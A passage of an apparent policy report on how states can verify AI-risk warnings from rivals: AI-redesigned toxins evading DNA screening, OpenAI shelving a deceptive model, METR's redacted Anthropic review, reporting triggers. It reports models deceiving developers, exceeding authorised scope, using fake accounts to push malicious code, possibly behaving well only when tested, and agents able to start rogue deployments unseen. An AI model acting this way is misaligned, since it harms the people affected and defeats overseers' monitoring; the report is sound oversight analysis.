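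For the same reason, the published flaws are weak evidence about the model's overall ability. Anthropic chose the examples, and even if they are all real, they don't show how often the model fails, how much help it had or whether an older model could have done the same. On those questions, a government without access could rely only on what Anthropic and those it had given access said. For Beijing, these included a government agency of an American ally and companies that were using the model free of charge. Its position was closer to what game theorists call cheap talk, so it could reasonably believe a general claim that the ability was serious, but not a precise measurement of it.

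A government in this position could learn more by testing its own models. It could give them the old versions of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, without saying where the flaws were, and count how many the models found. This wouldn't show what Mythos Preview could do, but it would help the government estimate how soon people with ordinary models could do the same, which is more urgent.

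## An AI-made gap in DNA screening, disclosed in October 2025

Anthropic could safely publish a software flaw once the maintainers had repaired it, and outsiders could then test the old version. Evidence about dangerous biology, however, may never become safe to publish. A Microsoft-led team faced this problem when it found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that suppliers of made-to-order DNA failed to recognise them. The team published its study in *Science* on 2 October 2025, two years after the discovery, and withheld part of the evidence.

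### What the screening missed

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order largely determines the protein's shape and therefore its function. A scientist who wants to study a new protein usually orders DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier. Careful suppliers check who the customer is and use software to screen the order for similarities to known toxins and parts of dangerous viruses.

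AI protein-design tools weaken this check because they can propose new chains of amino acids that should fold into much the same shape as an existing protein. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Medical researchers use the same tools to design drugs and vaccines.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, generated thousands of variants of ricin, a potent plant toxin, on a computer. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their own screening software. Up to 100% got past it, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports a similar result but says four companies took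 part in the pilot.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to four screening tools and 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. The researchers used software to predict the shapes of about 70,000 variants. They counted a variant as more likely to work if its predicted shape was close to the original's and the prediction was confident. Before the repairs, the tools differed greatly in how well they detected the variants more likely to work, and Wittmann recalls in a Microsoft podcast that in some cases they flagged "barely anything". After the repairs, the tools caught about 97% of these variants on average.

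The team didn't make any of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic, as The Tech points out. A predicted shape is only a rough guide to what a protein does. A later laboratory study investigated the question safely by redesigning harmless proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's conclusion that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the repaired software. That is reassuring about the present, but it doesn't show how many working toxins the old software would have missed.

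Wittmann and colleagues also gave the repaired tools a harder test. Two of the four handled it without further changes, and alternative versions of the other two performed better than the originals. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does might replace it, but none is ready for use.

### A quick repair and a slow publication

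According to Wittmann, the major screening platforms had a repair for the ricin variants within a week or two. The team then had to find out whether it worked for other proteins. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others. Around July 2024 the team disclosed the flaw and the repair together to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

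American officials knew about the gap long before it was disclosed. Greg McKelvey, whom The Tech describes as the National Security Council's biosecurity lead at the time, saw the first paper at the October 2023 workshop and told the team that they probably didn't want to distribute it. A White House science official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a term for a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

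Deciding what to publish took longest, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate. Some experts told the team that nobody could build defences without the details. Others thought nobody should share any details because an engineered epidemic would be so catastrophic. The argument for sharing them is much stronger for people who write screening software than for the general public, who don't build these defences.

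### Proof that could help an attacker

To prove the gap fully, the team would have to release the redesigned sequences, a record of which ones each tool missed, and the program that produced the sequences. The team concluded that releasing all this might make an attacker's work easier. But withholding evidence makes a warning less convincing. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, recalls that scientists found the cautious first draft of December 2024 more persuasive than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained some data. Science's reviewers still asked for details that the team had withheld.

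For each item, the authors asked whether publishing it would add to what an attacker could already do with public tools. This test let them restore a good deal of material they had left out of the draft.

A list of sequences that used to pass screening is of little use against a supplier that has installed the software repair. But if one of the redesigned proteins is toxic, it will stay toxic after the repair, and its sequence would still help anyone who could obtain the DNA without screening. So nobody can say when the design of a toxin will be safe to reveal, whereas Anthropic could set a deadline for revealing the documents behind its hashes.

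The timing of an announcement is also harder to manage. As Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, the flaws that researchers find in screening software tend to affect several tools at once, because they come from changes in biological understanding or problems in public data. If a company announced such a flaw as soon as it had fixed its own tool, it could expose every supplier that used a competitor's tool.

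Someone would have to make the redesigned ricin to test whether it was poisonous. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ricin among its most tightly controlled substances, so a government that made new versions to support a warning might appear to be running a weapons programme.

### Who may see the evidence

The team published the paper but deposited the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva where Alexanian is technical lead. She describes three tiers. The lowest contains the redesigned sequences, the next adds the record of which ones the tools flagged, and the highest contains the code.

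Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian says most people with a genuine reason should be able to get access, so the rules focus on grounds for refusal. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they have none, and IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and lets them reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running. The rules allow IBBIS to release material if the risk subsides.

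Wittmann and colleagues used the same arrangement for their 2026 data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access to the AI tools themselves.

A foreign ministry might find the IBBIS scheme less useful than a university researcher would. The committee would have to decide whether a rival's military laboratory had a legitimate purpose, and a scientist who had promised confidentiality might not be free to brief their own government. A rival could also question IBBIS's independence, since Microsoft funded the scheme and Alexanian helped to write the study. A state can make DNA in its own laboratories, though, and doesn't need to get past a commercial supplier, so the main danger in showing a government the evidence may be a leak.

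Under Carnegie and Carson's proposal for secret intelligence, outsiders would see only an international organisation's conclusions. IBBIS lets approved outsiders examine the evidence and draw their own conclusions. This should be more convincing to a government whose scientists can get approval.

### Grading the claims

| Claim | A supplier that took part in the tests | A foreign government |
|---|---|---|
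| Screening software missed the redesigned sequences | By evidence handed over, which it ran on its own software | Only through access that IBBIS controls |
| The repair works | By evidence handed over | Only through access that IBBIS controls |
| The redesigned proteins are toxic | Not at all | Not at all |
| Nobody has exploited the gap | By its own observation, but only for orders it kept on record | Not at all, beyond the records of suppliers in its own country |

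A government with good protein scientists could also have repeated the experiment and tested suppliers on its own territory. It could then have confirmed for itself that a gap existed, but not the detection rates reported in the Science paper. But repeating the experiment would also have created a second collection of potentially dangerous designs that someone would have to guard.

### Orders that cross borders

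Customers can order DNA from suppliers abroad, so a gap at one supplier can endanger people in many countries. How far the harm would spread depends on what the buyer makes. A contagious virus could reach the country sending the warning from wherever it was released. Most of the proteins in the study were toxins, and a toxin such as ricin harms only the people exposed to it. The ten viral proteins were only parts of viruses and can't infect anyone by themselves. For toxins, countries share the hazard mainly through the DNA trade, since someone planning an attack in the country sending the warning could buy from a foreign supplier that had never installed the fix.

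*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the least careful suppliers limit the protection everyone gets. Of more than 700 known suppliers, the public can identify only 69 that screen, although others may screen without advertising it. Suppliers that screen pay for a benefit everyone shares, and competitors that don't can charge less and deliver faster.

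This affects whom a sender should warn. Suppose that ten countries have suppliers, none has installed the repair, and the sender loses 20 if an attacker's order gets through. If the attacker chooses a country at random, a repair in one country reduces the sender's expected loss by 2. In the yes/no game, s is then 2, so with k = 3 the sender wouldn't warn any single country. If the attacker searches for an unrepaired supplier, the sender saves nothing until all ten countries have installed the repair, at which point it saves the whole 20.

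However the attacker chooses, the sender gains 20 if all ten countries act. If k is 3 per country, warning them all would lose the sender 30, so it would stay silent. But much of k here is the risk that the evidence leaks. If the sender distributes only the repair, k might fall to 1 per country, or 10 in total, and a joint warning would be worthwhile. The team did something similar when it told the whole consortium at once and directed members to the updated software.

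Suppliers outside the consortium may need a different incentive to screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) suggest in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. Zakaria and colleagues report that by June 2026 the European Union and New Zealand had also proposed binding rules, while the United Kingdom relied on voluntary guidance.

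### Acting without the full proof

Disclosure theory fits the suppliers that ran the tests. Microsoft could have chosen which variants to give them, but it couldn't fake a failure on their own software. Such selection wouldn't matter much, because a supplier can decide that a known failure is worth repairing without knowing how often its software fails in general.

A foreign government without access to the data has little way to verify the warning, but it can respond at little expense. If the repair costs 0.1 units and would prevent a loss of 50 units if the hazard is real, a 0.2% chance of a real hazard is enough to justify installing it. Even a warning from a sender the government deeply distrusts could therefore be enough.

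A repair has drawbacks. One tool in the 2026 tests wrongly flagged many harmless sequences, and such errors can delay legitimate research. A rival might also suspect that foreign software would report its scientists' orders abroad. IBBIS hosts its own screening tool, the Common Mechanism, in Switzerland so that it doesn't appear to belong to any one country's system.

A sender that asked a rival to stop using protein-design tools would need much better evidence, because the rival would lose medical research and the sender might gain from the rival's delay. The most convincing evidence would be proof that the redesigned toxins work, which Microsoft didn't have. Neither cheap-talk theory nor disclosure theory covers the claim that the toxins work, since both assume that the sender knows whether it is true.

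As with Anthropic's unrepaired flaws, refusing to publish dangerous evidence isn't a sign that the evidence is weak. In Verrecchia's model, only the sender bears the cost of disclosure, but publishing a toxin's design could also harm the receiver, who may therefore prefer that the sender keep it secret. A dishonest sender can exploit this by claiming that its evidence is too dangerous to show.

Depositing the evidence with a body such as IBBIS makes that bluff riskier, because any approved applicant might discover that the evidence is missing or doesn't support the warning.

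## Findings that only the laboratory can see

IBBIS will let an approved scientist examine the evidence behind the Microsoft team's warning. Nobody seems to keep a comparable archive of what AI developers learn about their own unreleased models, so each company decides who may look and how much they may disclose. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI said a new model was too deceptive to release, and an outside reviewer said Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Either finding could matter a great deal to a foreign government, which could check very little of it.

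### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it did so because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers call behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended misalignment. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions.

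Members of the public couldn't run the model, so they had to guess what "deception" meant. Jain's description fits both an agent that claims to have run a test it skipped, which is a nuisance, and one that hides a plan from its operators, which could be the start of an emergency.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for its restraint but objected that a private company should not make such decisions alone. Governments may hear little more than the public does. In late November a British MP asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to American officials about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. The minister replied that the AI Security Institute was still testing the most capable models before deployment, but did not mention the pause (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

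### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, which had helped to investigate OpenAI's runaway agents, spent more than eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate wouldn't have surprised them. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

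The published case relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

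Unreleased models made a large difference to this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models' scores count against that reading. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to those models.

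METR was allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted non-public information, which Anthropic had the right to do. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even the full text might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

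METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean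 well below two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

A committee of the British parliament then asked for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that a case against publication is not a case against confidential disclosure, and asked for a private copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic refused this committee even though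 Britain is an American ally whose AI Security Institute already tests its models, so a committee in Beijing could hardly expect a better answer.

### Looking for misalignment with the company's own report

METR's October review addressed the harder question of whether Anthropic's models might have harmful aims that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight main claims that this risk was low. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing.

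Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

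So even with the company's cooperation and access to its confidential text, expert reviewers could endorse the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. They could test the reasoning more easily than the facts. In May, METR (2026) had likewise found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey of too few staff.

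The table grades the main claims in both cases from the point of view of a rival government.

| Claim | How a rival government could check it | What it had by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra | By its own observation | The missing release |
| The model was more deceptive than its predecessor | Only through access OpenAI controls | Jain's word |
| Anthropic's released models are improving faster | By its own observation | Public test scores, open to more than one reading |
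| Its unreleased models are improving faster too | Only through access Anthropic controls | METR's estimate, without most of the best evidence |
| AI is causing most of the speed-up | Only through access Anthropic controls, and then only in part | METR's guess |
| A particular model has no hidden harmful aims | Not at all | An argument that METR found inadequate |

### Evidence that helps the rival it convinces

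The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analysed a similar trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each would have to let the other check. The inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes less secure. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors looking for forbidden weapons could also learn things that would help an enemy attack the regime.

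AI research is hard to inspect without leaking secrets. An inspector can count missile silos without learning how to build a missile, but one who learns how much each change in training improved a model also learns which changes to copy. In the yes/no game, the leaked secrets add to k, as they did when a warning about stolen weights could have given China a copy. A developer may therefore be willing to admit a hazard but not to hand over the proof. METR's readers received something close to an admission without proof.

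Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma concerns spies and wrongdoers who adapt once they know what the accuser can see. Anthropic is concerned about competitors, who could gain from the evidence even if they had done nothing wrong. A company with weak evidence could give the same reason for secrecy, but METR said the redacted evidence was informative, which makes that explanation less likely for readers who trust METR.

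### Ways to check a finding without taking the secrets home

Joint testing is the most developed method. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety in the summer of 2025 and published the results. An international network of government AI institutes has also run joint exercises since 2024, though China doesn't belong to it. In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered which kinds of safety research geopolitical rivals could share, and found verification methods and common testing protocols among the more suitable.

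Organisations that test a model together can still disagree about what the results mean. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the British test, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real programmer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they recognised that they were in a test. The two organisations are on friendly terms and couldn't settle this question, so hostile ones probably won't either.

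A second method is to send in an auditor whom both sides trust. American auditors have gained access quickly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its spring study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. But METR said in 2025 that its review methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for such audits, from short inspections to continuous checks that should work even on a deceptive company. Present audits are near the bottom of that scale, well short of the level near the top that rival states would need.

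Beijing might not trust METR anyway. It is based in California and lists among its partners an American government consortium, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. A body with Chinese and American staff might be more credible to both governments, but each would worry about what information the other's staff took back to their own government.

A secure facility could reduce that worry. Inspectors would examine the model and the records in a guarded room, and only an agreed conclusion would leave it. Companies already do a simple version of this when they let reviewers work on their premises. If the two sides were rivals, the room would have to protect both, because the inspectors could steal the model and the hosts could learn what the inspectors were testing for. The inspectors would also need to confirm that the hosts hadn't substituted a tamer or more alarming model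 for the one under discussion.

Hardware-based proofs might solve the last problem. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement of exactly which program and files they used. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype of what they call an attestable audit. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test questions. Neither sees the other's material, and both receive a signed score. The prototype worked on Meta's Llama 3.1, which is smaller than the models at issue here and, unlike them, public.

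The signatures aren't yet secure against a state. In October 2025 American researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys behind such signatures. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a government has if the machine is on its territory. A 2025 review by Mauricio Baker and colleagues found that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways, using chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers. Most of the technology still had to be built or tested against serious attacks.

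A signed score would have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra by letting OpenAI prove that one file did worse than another on a named test without releasing either file. It would have been much less useful for METR's assessment, which drew on interviews, internal metrics and forecasts, because a chip can't certify, for example, that a researcher told the truth about where the ideas came from.

### Why a rival discounts alarming evidence

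*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, considers two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both know that an alarming message could be a trick to slow the receiver down.

The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which laboratories demand too much evidence before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safety project sets a laboratory back by 5 and would prevent a loss of 50. Acting is worthwhile once the probability of the hazard reaches 10%. But if a laboratory that acts alone also loses 20 by falling behind its rival, it will wait until the probability reaches 50%. At 30%, both laboratories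 would be better off if both acted, but neither will go first, so a true warning that raises their estimates from 5% to 30% has no effect.

The second result is that a sender can damage trust by selecting evidence to make a danger look worse. The British test of Mythos 5 shows why the selection matters. If an institute handed over only nine disturbing transcripts, the receiver couldn't tell whether they came from 43 runs or 43,000. A receiver that suspects such selection will also discount the sender's next set of transcripts, even if that set is representative.

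The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the receiver is close to verifying the evidence for itself. Bayes' rule gives one reason. Suppose a receiver will act if it thinks the danger is at least 10% likely, and it thinks there is an even chance that the sender would raise the alarm whether or not the danger is real. If its estimate starts at 2%, a warning raises it to only about 4%. If its own tests have already raised the estimate to 8%, the same warning raises it to about 15%, and the receiver acts. A sender is also less likely to exaggerate to a laboratory that may soon run the same experiment.

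This is encouraging for China and the United States, because both have companies that train advanced models. A Chinese developer can look for false reports in its own agents' work and notice whether AI is speeding up its own research. A country without advanced laboratories can't make these checks. The developer can also use public data. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That analysis doesn't show what is happening inside Anthropic, but it makes METR's estimate less surprising. However, the receivers best able to confirm a warning are also the competitors best able to use any secrets that come with it.

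### How close these cases are to cheap talk

Jain's account of the tests is about as close to cheap talk as a real warning can be for a rival with no access. The claim about Anthropic's speed is slightly more credible because METR examined the evidence and would lose its reputation if caught misreporting it. Mowshowitz complains that people inside the laboratories had already been saying much the same thing, but many observers believed it only when METR said it. Those observers evidently trusted an outsider more than the company, even though most of the best evidence was redacted.

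Cheap-talk theory also assumes that the receiver knows which way the sender is biased, and Anthropic's bias isn't obvious. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear to be making fast progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and a dramatic finding would support that call. But a company that feared regulation, or wanted to hide its lead, would prefer a low figure, and the public wording in August leaned that way. A receiver that doesn't know whether to adjust a number upwards or downwards can do little except treat it as imprecise.

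One objection is that OpenAI did more than talk, since it gave up a product launch. This is evidence that the model was bad if a company with a sound model would not have done the same. Suppose that releasing a sound model earns 5, while releasing a deceptive one earns 5 and then loses 12 in lawsuits and lost trust. A company with a deceptive model will shelve it to avoid the loss. A company with a sound model will shelve it only if pretending the model is deceptive earns more than 5. Customers and friendly governments are unlikely to reward it that well, so they can infer that OpenAI thought the model was bad. A rival government can infer less if the warning comes with a request to halt training in its own country, because a halt could easily be worth 8 to an American company, more than the 5 it gives up by shelving a sound model.

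The launch may also have been worth less than it seems. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded, so it gave up weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of models. If that reduces the loss from 5 to 2, a bluff needs to gain only 2 to be worthwhile. A cancelled launch can also have an innocent explanation, such as a model that is too expensive to run. But a company looking for an excuse would probably have chosen one less embarrassing than deception. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a problem with the model, but poor evidence of how serious it was. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model internally, which outsiders can't see.

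### A shared danger and a private advantage

The two findings differ most in whom they threaten. A misaligned model that never leaves the laboratory may endanger only its developer. But if the same training methods are producing deceptive models in both countries, and one of those models could escape, each state has a stake in the other's precautions. A sender could then say which behaviours it had found and suggest that the receiver test for them. The tests take little time, and the sender gains almost nothing if the receiver runs them needlessly, so even a rival could believe the suggestion was sincere.

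Faster research benefits the state that has it. Telling a rival about it would reveal that state's lead, and Ding's model of warnings suggests that the rival might respond by accelerating. Experts at a 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* called automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", which gives the leading state another reason to say nothing. If it does speak, it will probably propose limits. White's letter mentions Amodei's proposal for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The limit is meant to keep humans involved, but a government that is behind will notice that it also preserves the leader's position.

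Faster research is a shared danger if it leaves people unable to supervise the systems they are building. METR's estimate of speed doesn't establish that it does, and the claim is also partly a forecast. When Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Nobody can check a forecast in advance, even with access. A sender that wants a rival to take the danger seriously might do better to leave out how fast its research is going, describe a case in which its own supervision failed, and include a test that the rival could run on its own models.

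## How existing rules and the US–China channel sort incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic chose how much to disclose about their unreleased models. Reporting rules limit that choice by naming events that a company or government has to report. Each rule has a trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. Two older international agreements, on nuclear accidents and on disease, show how triggers have worked between states.

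### Nuclear accidents and epidemics

Governments drew up the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl explosion. A member must give notice if an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. This applies even if nobody has fallen ill. The member must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then share what it knows about the cause and the release, including its own radiation measurements, and answer other members' questions.

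Each member decides whether a release could matter abroad, and the convention doesn't give anyone the right to inspect. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's state nuclear company denied the plant was responsible. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the convention didn't apply. As in 1986, the countries the fallout reached could measure it but couldn't see the plant's records.

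The International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind almost every country. A country that learns of a worrying outbreak on its territory has to ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

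If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. It must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus or a new type of human influenza. The fourth question, about the risk of trade restrictions, is odd because those restrictions are the main thing a government has to fear from reporting. In the yes/no game they are part of k, the sender's loss from being believed, so the regulations count a risk that discourages reporting towards the duty to report.

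The WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. It asks the government concerned for verification, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government won't cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. But "verification" here means the government confirms or denies the report, and the WHO can't send inspectors without permission.

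The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much this procedure could achieve. WHO staff noticed public reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. China confirmed a cluster of cases on 3 January. On 14 January the WHO relayed a Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of the disease spreading between people, and on 20 January Chinese experts announced that it was spreading that way. The WHO's request got a fairly quick answer about the cluster, which was already public. The first answer to the more important question, whether the disease spread between people, was wrong, and only investigators with access to the patients could have checked it.

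### Triggers for AI in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention model weights, so their theft appears to count only if one of these results follows.

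The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. It gives a developer two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other harm. Serious breaches include the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company. A developer has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. It could still argue that a theft without any harm isn't a serious incident under the Act. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

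California's SB 53 has four triggers. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, but only if it causes harm such as death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues point out that only the fourth applies without confirmed harm.

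The table applies these triggers to the seven cases, on a plain reading of each text.

| Case | EU AI Act | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful, because the known harm was limited and the Act may not cover tests | Yes, if the Act covers tests | Only if the agents' conduct counts as deceiving the developer |
| A model copies itself across the internet | Once serious harm follows | Yes | Once somebody is hurt, or if it deceived its developer |
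| Spies use Claude to break into companies | Doubtful | Probably, as a cyberattack | Only if the harm is catastrophic |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Once serious harm follows | Yes | Once somebody is hurt |
| A new model turns out to be very good at hacking | No | No | No |
| DNA screening misses redesigned toxins | No | No | No |
| A laboratory finds that its model is deceptive | No | No | Only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it |

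Developers have other duties that partly fill the gaps. The Code requires a safety report before a model's release, and SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But none of these rules provides a direct warning to foreign governments outside the EU. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to state authorities or the federal government, and the law keeps the reports out of public records. The Chinese or Brazilian government would receive the warning only if someone in the US federal government decided to send it.

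### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well an escalation rule would sort real events. They designed a flowchart with eight criteria, drawn from AI laws and from rules on health, finance and other subjects. It asks in turn:

1. whether AI was a cause, and how confident the assessor is of that
2. whether existing law excludes the incident, as it may for military uses
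3. whether it belongs to one of the three kinds that deserve immediate escalation, which are help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of weights and loss of control
4. whether it shares a root cause with other recent incidents
5. what kind of harm occurred, and how severe it was
6. whether containing it requires other countries' help
7. whether it does irreversible damage in one country with effects in others
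8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere.

The possible outcomes are to escalate the incident internationally, to send an alert, or to discard it.

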